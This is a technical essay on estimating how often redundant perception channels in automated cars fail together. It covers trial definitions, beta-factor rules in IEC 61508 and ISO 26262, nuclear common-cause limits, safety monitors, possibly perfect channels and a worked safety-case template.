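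The 2017 example uses identical sensors, so it provides no data on dependence between different sensor types, a gap that Berk and colleagues still acknowledged in 2018. They added that their model cannot represent certain extreme forms of dependence. To account for known causes that disable a sensor, such as dirt on a lidar, they suggest calculating with fewer sensors for part of the driving time, for example three sensors for 80% and two for the remaining 20%.

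### What counts as one trial

The reduction in required testing also depends on how much driving counts as one trial. Gottschalk and colleagues' figure of 52 million frames is based on one-kilometre trials. If each 10-metre frame were a trial instead, the same formula would give only about 5 million frames for the same cars and roads. Berk and colleagues' figure of 40 hours is based on trials of 0.05 seconds, the length of one measurement cycle. It would be about 125 hours with half-second trials and about 400 hours with five-second trials.

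Shorter trials make joint failures look rarer because two failures count as joint only if they occur in the same trial. Counting them this way is reasonable if a failure ends with the trial and the next trial is unrelated to it. A camera that misses a pedestrian in dark clothes for three seconds violates both conditions. Treating a whole encounter as one trial, as Littlewood and colleagues recommended for systems that run continuously, reduces the required testing by less but is more realistic. The 3/n rule also requires independent trials, so a thousand consecutive frames of an empty motorway provide far less evidence than a thousand independent trials.

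### More tests in hard conditions

Tests in hard conditions produce joint failures faster than ordinary driving does. In the earlier example with two channels of the same kind, both missed the same 1% of objects in fog, and fog made up 1% of driving. A test with 10,000 foggy encounters would yield about 100 joint misses, while ordinary driving would need about a million encounters to yield as many. Multiplying the joint miss rate in fog by fog's share of driving gives fog's contribution to the overall joint miss rate.

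Berk and colleagues use the same weighting for single sensors. Their example region has 65% sunny, 15% cloudy, 15% rainy and 5% snowy driving, so 960,000 of the 19.2 million test hours would have to be in snow. Berk and colleagues later described a cheaper method for test tracks. Engineers vary rain, temperature and light, measure how each affects the sensors, and combine the results with how often those conditions occur on the road. These tests are repeatable to some extent, but engineers must know in advance which conditions matter. The method can also account for combinations of conditions only to a limited degree, because ten factors at three levels each would give 59,049 combinations.

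Tests in fog also provide no evidence about the 99% of driving without fog. Under the 3/n rule, that driving still requires nearly the full test distance, unless the developer assumes that the channels are independent in good conditions. The claim for most driving would then rest on an untested assumption, and the joint misses in the nuScenes recordings, which contain neither fog nor snow, are a reason to doubt it.

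### Disagreement as evidence without labels

Labelling is one of the largest costs, so Berk and colleagues developed a way to estimate error rates without it. For a given area at a given moment, each of three sensors reports either an object or no object, which makes eight possible combinations. The method estimates the detection rates, false alarm rates and frequency of objects that best explain how often each combination occurs. It can use recordings from customers' cars, which cover many more situations than a test fleet. Berk and colleagues state that it learns the correct rates as long as its model adequately describes the dependence between the sensors.

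This condition is hard to check from the same data. The shares of the eight combinations add up to 1, so they supply only seven separate numbers. Three independent sensors already have seven unknowns: a detection rate and a false alarm rate for each, and the share of moments in which an object is present. No numbers are left to estimate the dependence. Two channels supply three numbers for five unknowns, so the method cannot determine their error rates even if they are independent. Extra assumptions, such as known false alarm rates, can reduce the number of unknowns enough to solve this problem, but more recordings of the same kind would not add any separate numbers.

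Disagreement is still useful because whenever one channel reports an object and another doesn't, at least one of them is wrong. The sum of their error rates is therefore at least their rate of disagreement, and engineers can use the recordings to find cases to inspect.

When both channels miss the same object, however, their outputs agree just as they would on an empty road. This is why the earlier estimate, based on the channel disagreements reported by Cao and colleagues, fell so far short. If two channels disagree less after an update, they may have improved, or they may have started making the same mistakes.

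Recordings can reveal some shared misses afterwards. If a channel detects a pedestrian 20 metres ahead, engineers can go back one second in the recording and check whether either channel should have detected the person earlier. This works only if at least one channel eventually detects the object.

### Simulation and fleet data

Simulated recordings need no manual labels because the position of every object is already known, and engineers can simulate dense fog whenever they want it. Berk and colleagues point out that the developer has to know which physical effects matter and show that the simulator reproduces them realistically. In 2018, they knew of no simulation method that covered perception comprehensively.

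To reproduce joint failures, a simulator must model how errors in different sensors are related, as well as the errors in each sensor. For example, the same patch of fog has to weaken the camera image and the lidar echoes at the same moment and by the right amounts. If the simulator adds random errors to each sensor separately, the simulated failures will be independent whether or not the real ones are. Developers therefore need simultaneous recordings from real sensors to check the simulated dependence, but such recordings may not exist for the rarest joint failures.

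Cars already on the road could supply the roughly 9 billion miles that the direct test needs in Gottschalk and colleagues' favourable case. Mobileye says it can test parts of its perception system offline with data that its driver-assistance functions have collected over billions of miles. But only cars that carry both channels can record joint failures, and *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* noted in 2017 that few cars had lidar. Recordings from a car without lidar can be used to test the camera channel alone, but they can't show how often lidar would have failed with it.

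Gottschalk and colleagues mention that counting injuries instead of deaths would reduce the data needed about a hundredfold, but to draw conclusions about deaths, a developer would then have to assume that perception failures injure and kill people in the same proportion as today's accidents. The researchers also doubt that test results for weakly correlated channels would stay valid as places and traffic change. A fleet of 100,000 cars, each driving 20,000 kilometres a year, would need seven and a half years to cover 15 billion kilometres, and its developer would probably have replaced the networks several times by then.

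## How much credit should a safety case give to diversity?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for its intended use. If the system relies on two channels, the argument needs an estimate of how often both will fail together, and testing rarely provides one when the channels are reliable. Engineers in older industries therefore usually assume that some failures will coincide, and they give redundancy less credit than independence would allow.

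### The beta factor

The beta-factor model divides each channel's failures into two groups. A share β has a common cause that also takes down the other channel, and the rest occur independently. If each channel fails with probability p on a demand (an occasion on which the system has to act), then

P(both fail) = βp + [(1 − β)p]².

Suppose each channel fails once in 10,000 demands and β is 5%. Common causes then make both channels fail once in 200,000 demands, while independent failures coincide only about once in 110 million, so nearly all joint failures come from common causes. If the channels were fully independent, both would fail once in 100 million demands, about 500 times less often. For rare failures, β nearly equals the failure correlation r, but engineers usually assume β beforehand instead of calculating it from failure records.

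Part 6 of IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, gives a method for choosing β. *The Importance of Considering Common Cause with Redundant Systems*, a page by the safety consultancy exida, gives the range as 0.5% to 5% for programmable electronics and 1% to 10% for field equipment such as sensors and valves. For the channels above, a β of 0.5% means one joint failure in 2 million demands, and a β of 10% means one in 100,000.

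Govardhan Rao, Castellanos-Ardila and Punnekkat (2024), in *A Proposal for Enhancing IEC 61508 Methodology for the β-Factor Estimation*, describe how the scoring works. An engineer answers 37 questions about eight kinds of defence, including physical separation, diversity and staff training. Each answer earns points, which also depend on whether the system has diagnostic tests, and the total determines β. The method uses a separate value, β_D, for dangerous failures that the diagnostic tests detect:

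λ_CC = λ_DU·β + λ_DD·β_D.

λ_CC is the rate of common-cause failures, λ_DU the rate of undetected dangerous failures and λ_DD the rate of detected ones. A network that misses a pedestrian usually triggers no diagnostic alarm, so most missed detections would belong in the first term.

Govardhan Rao and colleagues point out that the standard gives no basis for the points. They propose 33 more questions and a different calculation, which caps β at 10% if the company's safety culture is strong, 20% if it is moderate and 30% if it is poor. An assessor's opinion of that culture can therefore triple β even if every other answer stays the same.

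### A hardware checklist and learned perception

IEC (2010) describes the method as one for "hardware-related" common-cause failures, and its questions suit that purpose. The extended checklist covers whether the channels have separate cables and circuit boards, and whether their sensors use different physical principles. A camera and a lidar would score well on many of these points. But none of the questions on separation, diversity and design covers whether two channels were trained on the same recordings or labels. The closest question is whether the channels contain separately developed software, and two teams that trained their networks on the same faulty labels could truthfully answer yes.

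Measured values for perception also lie far outside the standard's range. In Cao and colleagues' data, the lidar detector missed 58% of the objects that the camera detector missed, and the camera detector missed 78% of those that the lidar detector missed. The beta-factor model has only one β because it assumes that both channels fail equally often, so a developer using two different channels has to state which channel's failures β refers to. Both detectors missed far more objects than a production system should, so neither figure is a good estimate for a car on the road, but neither supports a value of 5% or 10%.

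β also changes with the weather. In the earlier example, two similar channels each miss 1 object in 10,000 in clear air and 1 in 10 in fog. In a region where 0.1% of driving is foggy, the second channel misses 5% of the objects that the first one misses. The figure is 9% in a region with 1% fog and nearly 10% in one with 5% fog. A checklist about cables and circuit boards would give the same β in all three regions.

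### What the road vehicle standards require

ISO 26262 adapts IEC 61508 to cars. It gives each safety requirement one of four integrity levels, from A to D, with D the most demanding. *ASIL-Decomposition and Related DFA for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) explains how developers can lower a level through decomposition. They split one requirement into redundant requirements, each of which achieves the safety goal alone, and assign them to sufficiently independent elements. A level D requirement might become two level B requirements. If the elements are not sufficiently independent, both requirements keep the original level.

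A dependent failure analysis has to show this independence by looking for common causes and for cascading failures, in which one element's failure makes another fail. exida's *ISO 26262 Independence and Related Terms* discusses the narrower concept of interference, a cascading failure that spreads from an element with a lower safety integrity level to one with a higher level. Preventing interference is not enough for decomposition. For example, separate computers can stop a software fault in one camera channel from spreading to another, but fog still affects both cameras.

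The analysis does not produce a joint failure probability, and its scope leaves out many perception errors. ISO (2018) limits Part 9, which contains the rules on decomposition and dependent failures, to hazards from malfunctioning behaviour and excludes nominal performance. A camera that cannot see through fog has not malfunctioned, so two channels could satisfy the decomposition rules and still miss the same pedestrian.

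The 2018 edition of Part 9 is still current, though ISO has marked it for revision. The comment period for a working draft of its successor closed on 3 March 2026, according to the Institute for Standardization of Serbia. Part 6, on software, is further along, and ISO has issued a draft for formal enquiry.

ISO 21448:2022 covers hazards that arise from the limits of perception and decision-making when nothing is broken, which ISO 26262 leaves out. ISO/PAS 8800 adapts both standards to machine learning and moves the focus from program code to data and tools. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) argues that ISO 21448 suggests breaking down the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into targets for its components but is vague about how, while ISO/PAS 8800 assumes this has already been done. A developer can use these standards to look for poor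 visibility and faulty training data as shared causes, but must look elsewhere for a figure for the resulting joint failures.

In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System*, a study of driverless freight trains, Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023) refer to UL 4600, an American standard that gives guidance on demonstrating the safety of autonomous products for certification. They concluded that a single learned channel could not meet the required hazard rate, and proposed adding a channel that uses conventional image processing without AI. Shared training labels could then no longer make both channels fail together, but both rely on cameras and would still lose contrast in the same fog. Gleirscher and colleagues rightly require a statistical test of independence in any case.

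### A factor of 100 from one assumption

Werling and colleagues describe the framework behind BMW's first Level 3 system, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h while the driver looks away. They illustrate the value of redundancy with a camera, a lidar and a radar, and a car that brakes if at least two of them detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 encounters, the three sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 pedestrians. After allowing for the small sample, the estimated miss probabilities are 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002. If the misses are independent, at least two sensors miss the same pedestrian with probability

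p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃ ≈ 0.000011.

Testing the complete system to the same level would take about 100,000 successful stops instead of 1,000 encounters. Werling and colleagues justify assuming independence "in this first analysis" because the sensors use different technologies.

Suppose the third sensor also misses 5% of the pedestrians the second one misses. The probability that these two fail together is 0.05 × 2/1002, or about 0.0001, which is nine times the original result for all three pairs combined. The 1,000 encounters contain only three misses, so they could not have revealed a dependence of this size. The example is deliberately simplified, and BMW's framework includes a separate analysis of dependent performance in its validation phase.

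### Claim limits in nuclear protection

*Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) describes the protection system of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. Either of two channels can shut down the reactor. The primary channel has about 100,000 lines of software, and the secondary channel is hard-wired and much simpler. The primary channel was required to fail no more than once in 1,000 demands.

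In UK civil nuclear systems, the recommended limit for common-cause faults is 1 in 100,000, so a safety case should not claim that they are rarer than that. This limit has a different effect from a beta factor:

| Each channel fails once in | Joint failures if independent | With β = 5% | With the nuclear limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 200,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
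| 100,000 | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 2 million | 1 in 100,000 |

With a fixed β, the claim keeps improving as the channels improve. The limit prevents this, and in the last row a second channel gets no credit. This answers Littlewood's objection that improving each channel may leave the common failures unchanged.

Car makers could not simply copy the nuclear limit, because cars meet hazards much more often than reactors need emergency shutdowns. At this limit, a reactor that needs one shutdown a year would fail to get it about once in 100,000 years. If a car's perception had to prevent a collision every 100 kilometres, the same limit would allow one failure in 10 million kilometres. Gottschalk and colleagues' target for perception was one fatal accident in 5 billion kilometres. Even if only a small share of failures were fatal, a car maker would probably have to claim more reliability than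 nuclear assessors accept.

### A monitor that reads the planner's object list

Many designs for automated cars add a safety monitor that checks the planned path and brakes if it leads to a collision. A monitor that reads the same object list as the planner can catch a path that leads towards a listed pedestrian. But if the pedestrian is missing from the list, both will treat the path as clear, however carefully engineers have verified the monitor.

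Suppose the planner produces a dangerous path in 1 of 10,000 encounters, and 80% of these errors come from missing objects. A monitor that catches 99% of the remaining errors leaves

0.80 + 0.20 × 0.01 = 0.802

of the dangerous paths in place. In effect, β is about 80%. Making the monitor perfect would lower it only to exactly 80%. The monitor may still be worth having as protection against planning errors, but the safety case cannot count it as a second perception channel.

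Giving the monitor its own sensor helps it detect objects that the main sensor cannot see. Bloomfield and colleagues used lidar on a golf cart to watch the camera's blind spot and override the main system if something came too close. In their laboratory tests, the lidar sometimes failed to detect an obstacle there or measured its distance poorly, so a separate sensor needs its own testing.

If the monitor's network learned from the same labels as the main one, the two may also ignore the same kinds of object. This can happen even with different sensors, because datasets such as nuScenes and K-Radar use one set of labelled boxes for all of them. The table compares three monitors for a car whose main channel uses a camera:

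| Reason for the dangerous path | Monitor uses the planner's object list | Own lidar, network trained on the same labels | Own lidar, geometric detector without training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner ignores a listed object | Can catch it | Can catch it | Can catch it |
| Darkness hides the object from the camera | No help | Can catch it | Can catch it |
| The labels leave out this kind of object | No help | Probably little help | Can catch it if the object is large enough |
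| Dense fog hides the object from camera and lidar | No help | No help | No help |

A separate sensor is also useless if the car ignores its warnings. On 8 February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped over Europe because the tanks feeding them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The computer that controlled pumping between tanks could not send its commands. Littlewood and Rushby recount that a separate device also measured the fuel levels, but the warning system ignored its alarm unless both fuel computers had failed. The crew landed safely in Amsterdam. A car would have the same flaw if it acted on its monitor's lidar only when the main network reported low confidence.

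### Crediting a channel with being fault-free

Littlewood and Rushby propose a way to combine two channels without assuming that they fail independently. Channel A is complex and fails with probability p_A on a demand. Channel B is so simple that it may have no faults at all, in which case it will never fail. They call such a channel "possibly perfect" and write p_B for the probability that it is not perfect. The argument has three steps:

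1. The system fails only if both channels fail, and B can fail only if it has a fault.
2. Assume the worst, that a faulty B fails every time A does. The system then fails with the probability that A fails and B has a fault.
3. Whether B has a fault is the same for every demand. A failure of A may show that this demand is hard, but it does not change whether B contains a fault.

Therefore

P(system fails) ≤ p_A × p_B.

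This multiplication is valid, unlike multiplying two failure probabilities, because hard inputs make two ordinary channels fail together but cannot create a fault in B. A single observed failure of B disproves the claim that B is perfect, and the developer then has to replace the channel.

Assessors do not know p_A and p_B exactly, and the same doubt may affect their estimates of both. For example, if A fails a test because the developers misunderstood a requirement, B's developers may have misunderstood it too. Littlewood and Rushby add a term C for such shared doubts, so with P_A and P_B as the assessors' estimates the bound becomes roughly

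C + P_A × P_B.

They consider 1 in 100,000 a plausible value for C, 1 in 1,000 for P_A and 1 in 100 for P_B. The total, C + P_A × P_B, is then 2 in 100,000, and half of it comes from C. If P_A and P_B both fell to 1 in 10,000, their product would be 1 in 100 million, but the total would still be just over 1 in 100,000.

For a monitor, they replace C with M, the rate of failures from parts the monitor shares with the main system. They expect good design to keep M small. In the example with the shared object list, 80% of the dangerous paths fall under M, so proving the monitor's software correct would hardly help.

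### Could a perception channel be fault-free?

A second perception channel would have to be simple enough to verify and reliable under every condition in the claim. The best candidate here is the lidar detector in Perception Simplex, a design that Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, describe and extend. One of them is Lui Sha, who had earlier favoured one well-funded program over three cheaper ones. The detector groups lidar points by geometry, without any training. An analysis of its algorithm guarantees that it will detect an obstacle of height y at distance x if

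y ≥ kx + b,

where k and b depend on the sensor and the settings. Take k = 0.01 and b = 0.2 metres as an illustration. The detector is then certain to find an obstacle 0.7 metres high at 50 metres, but one 0.3 metres high, such as a person lying on the road, only at 10 metres. With the reaction time and braking used earlier, a car could stop within these distances from about 83 km/h and 32 km/h. The guarantee therefore translates into a speed limit that depends on the smallest obstacle the claim covers.

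The software could plausibly be fault-free in Littlewood and Rushby's sense, but their claim has to cover the whole channel, including the sensor. Bansal and colleagues also state that the guarantee holds only within certain validity limits. In the fog example, the lidar's range for one object dropped from 150 to about 28 metres, and a proof about the algorithm cannot make up for echoes the sensor doesn't receive.

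Suppose the main channel misses 1 object in 10,000 in clear air and 1 in 10 in fog, fog makes up 1% of encounters, and the guarantee applies only in clear air. Let P_B be 1 in 100. Leaving C aside, the bound is

0.01 × 0.1 + 0.99 × 0.0001 × 0.01 ≈ 0.001.

The first term comes from fog, where the second channel gets no credit. Multiplying the main channel's overall miss rate by P_B would have given 0.000011, about 90 times too low. The car could slow down or stop in fog, but it would need a fog detector. If the detector overlooks 1% of foggy encounters, those encounters alone add 1 in 100,000 to the joint miss rate. Recognising fog is also a perception task, and a detector that relies on the main camera could fail together with it.

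Littlewood and Rushby exclude this kind of uncertainty from perfection for a similar reason. How well a sign matches the real event varies from case to case, so they treat it as a matter of reliability. On 12 May 1997, for example, a monitor on American Airlines Flight 903 treated roll rates above 40 degrees per second as a sign of faulty data and triggered a reset. The aircraft had stalled and really was rolling that fast, so the pilots lost their displays while trying to recover. The monitor worked as specified, but a high roll rate was a poor sign of a data fault. The same reasoning applies to a cluster of lidar points, which is only a sign of an obstacle.

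False detections make the claim even harder to support. A geometric detector that cannot tell a plastic bag from a concrete block may trigger an emergency stop for either. Littlewood and Rushby suggest that the probability of such a fault in a monitor may need to be as low as 1 in a million if false alarms have serious consequences. Bansal and colleagues reduce unnecessary stops by first sending the violated safety limits back to the main planner. The car stops only if the planner's new path also violates them.

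Their newer design also lets the safety layer use lane boundaries from a learned network, under stated conditions. One condition that can justify this is that no faults pass between the lane detector and the main obstacle detector. But this condition, as defined, allows both detectors to use the same camera images, so glare could disable both at once. The safety layer might then check the wrong lane for obstacles while the main detector is disabled. No perception channel described here qualifies as possibly perfect in all weather, though a geometric lidar detector might qualify for large obstacles in clear air at limited speed.

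### The form of a defensible claim

A claim about two ordinary perception channels should name the causes they share and set a bound for each operating condition. *The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) provides a template for a single component that a developer could adapt. It starts with the probability of a crash caused by misperception and breaks this down by driving situation and by the sequence of errors that would cause the crash, such as overlooking an oncoming car for several frames while waiting to turn left. It then breaks down the error rates by conditions that affect perception. The bounds at each level follow mathematically from those below, so only the lowest level depends on test results.

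For two channels, the error rates at the lowest level have to be joint miss rates. Here is an invented claim for a camera channel and a lidar channel that detect pedestrians:

| Condition and share of encounters | Named shared causes | Evidence | Joint misses within the condition | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, 90% | Partial occlusion, labelling errors | Joint counts from road tests with rechecked labels | 1 in 100,000 | 0.000009 |
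| Rain and spray, 8% | Drops in the air and on covers | Simultaneous recordings with independent position data | 1 in 10,000 | 0.000008 |
| Low sun, 1% | Sunlight entering both receivers | Track tests facing the sun | 1 in 1,000 | 0.00001 |
| Fog, 1% | Droplets scattering light | Tests at measured visibilities | 1 in 50 | 0.0002 |

The total is 0.000227, and fog accounts for 88% of it. If the developer excludes fog from the permitted conditions and shows that the car reliably recognises it, the total falls to 0.000027.

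This sum covers only causes the developer has thought of and tested. A residual β should cover the rest, such as objects missing from both the training labels and the test labels. If the camera misses 1 pedestrian in 1,000 outside fog, a residual β of 5% adds 0.00005, almost twice the contribution of all the named causes. The total claim is then 0.000077, or about 1 in 13,000, which credits the lidar channel with reducing misses 13-fold. Bloomfield and colleagues report that diverse pairs of conventional programs fail 10 to 100 times less often on average than single programs, so 13-fold is near the lower end of that range. Their average comes from conventional software, and a particular pair of networks may not do as well.

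The value chosen for the residual β needs its own justification. If the lidar channel caught all of 59 unrelated camera misses, a developer could claim with 95% confidence that it misses no more than 5% of such cases. That evidence would cover only the kinds of miss that occurred in the test. For unknown causes, β remains a judgement, and the developer should state this in the safety case instead of taking a value from the IEC range.

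False detections need a separate table. The claim should also name the exact network versions, because retraining can create new common failures.

Stating the result as a number also lets an operator check it in service. A fleet that meets a million pedestrians outside fog should have at most about 77 joint misses. A count well above that would refute the claim. A lower count would be weaker evidence in its favour, because an operator may never learn about a pedestrian whom both channels missed and the car did not hit.
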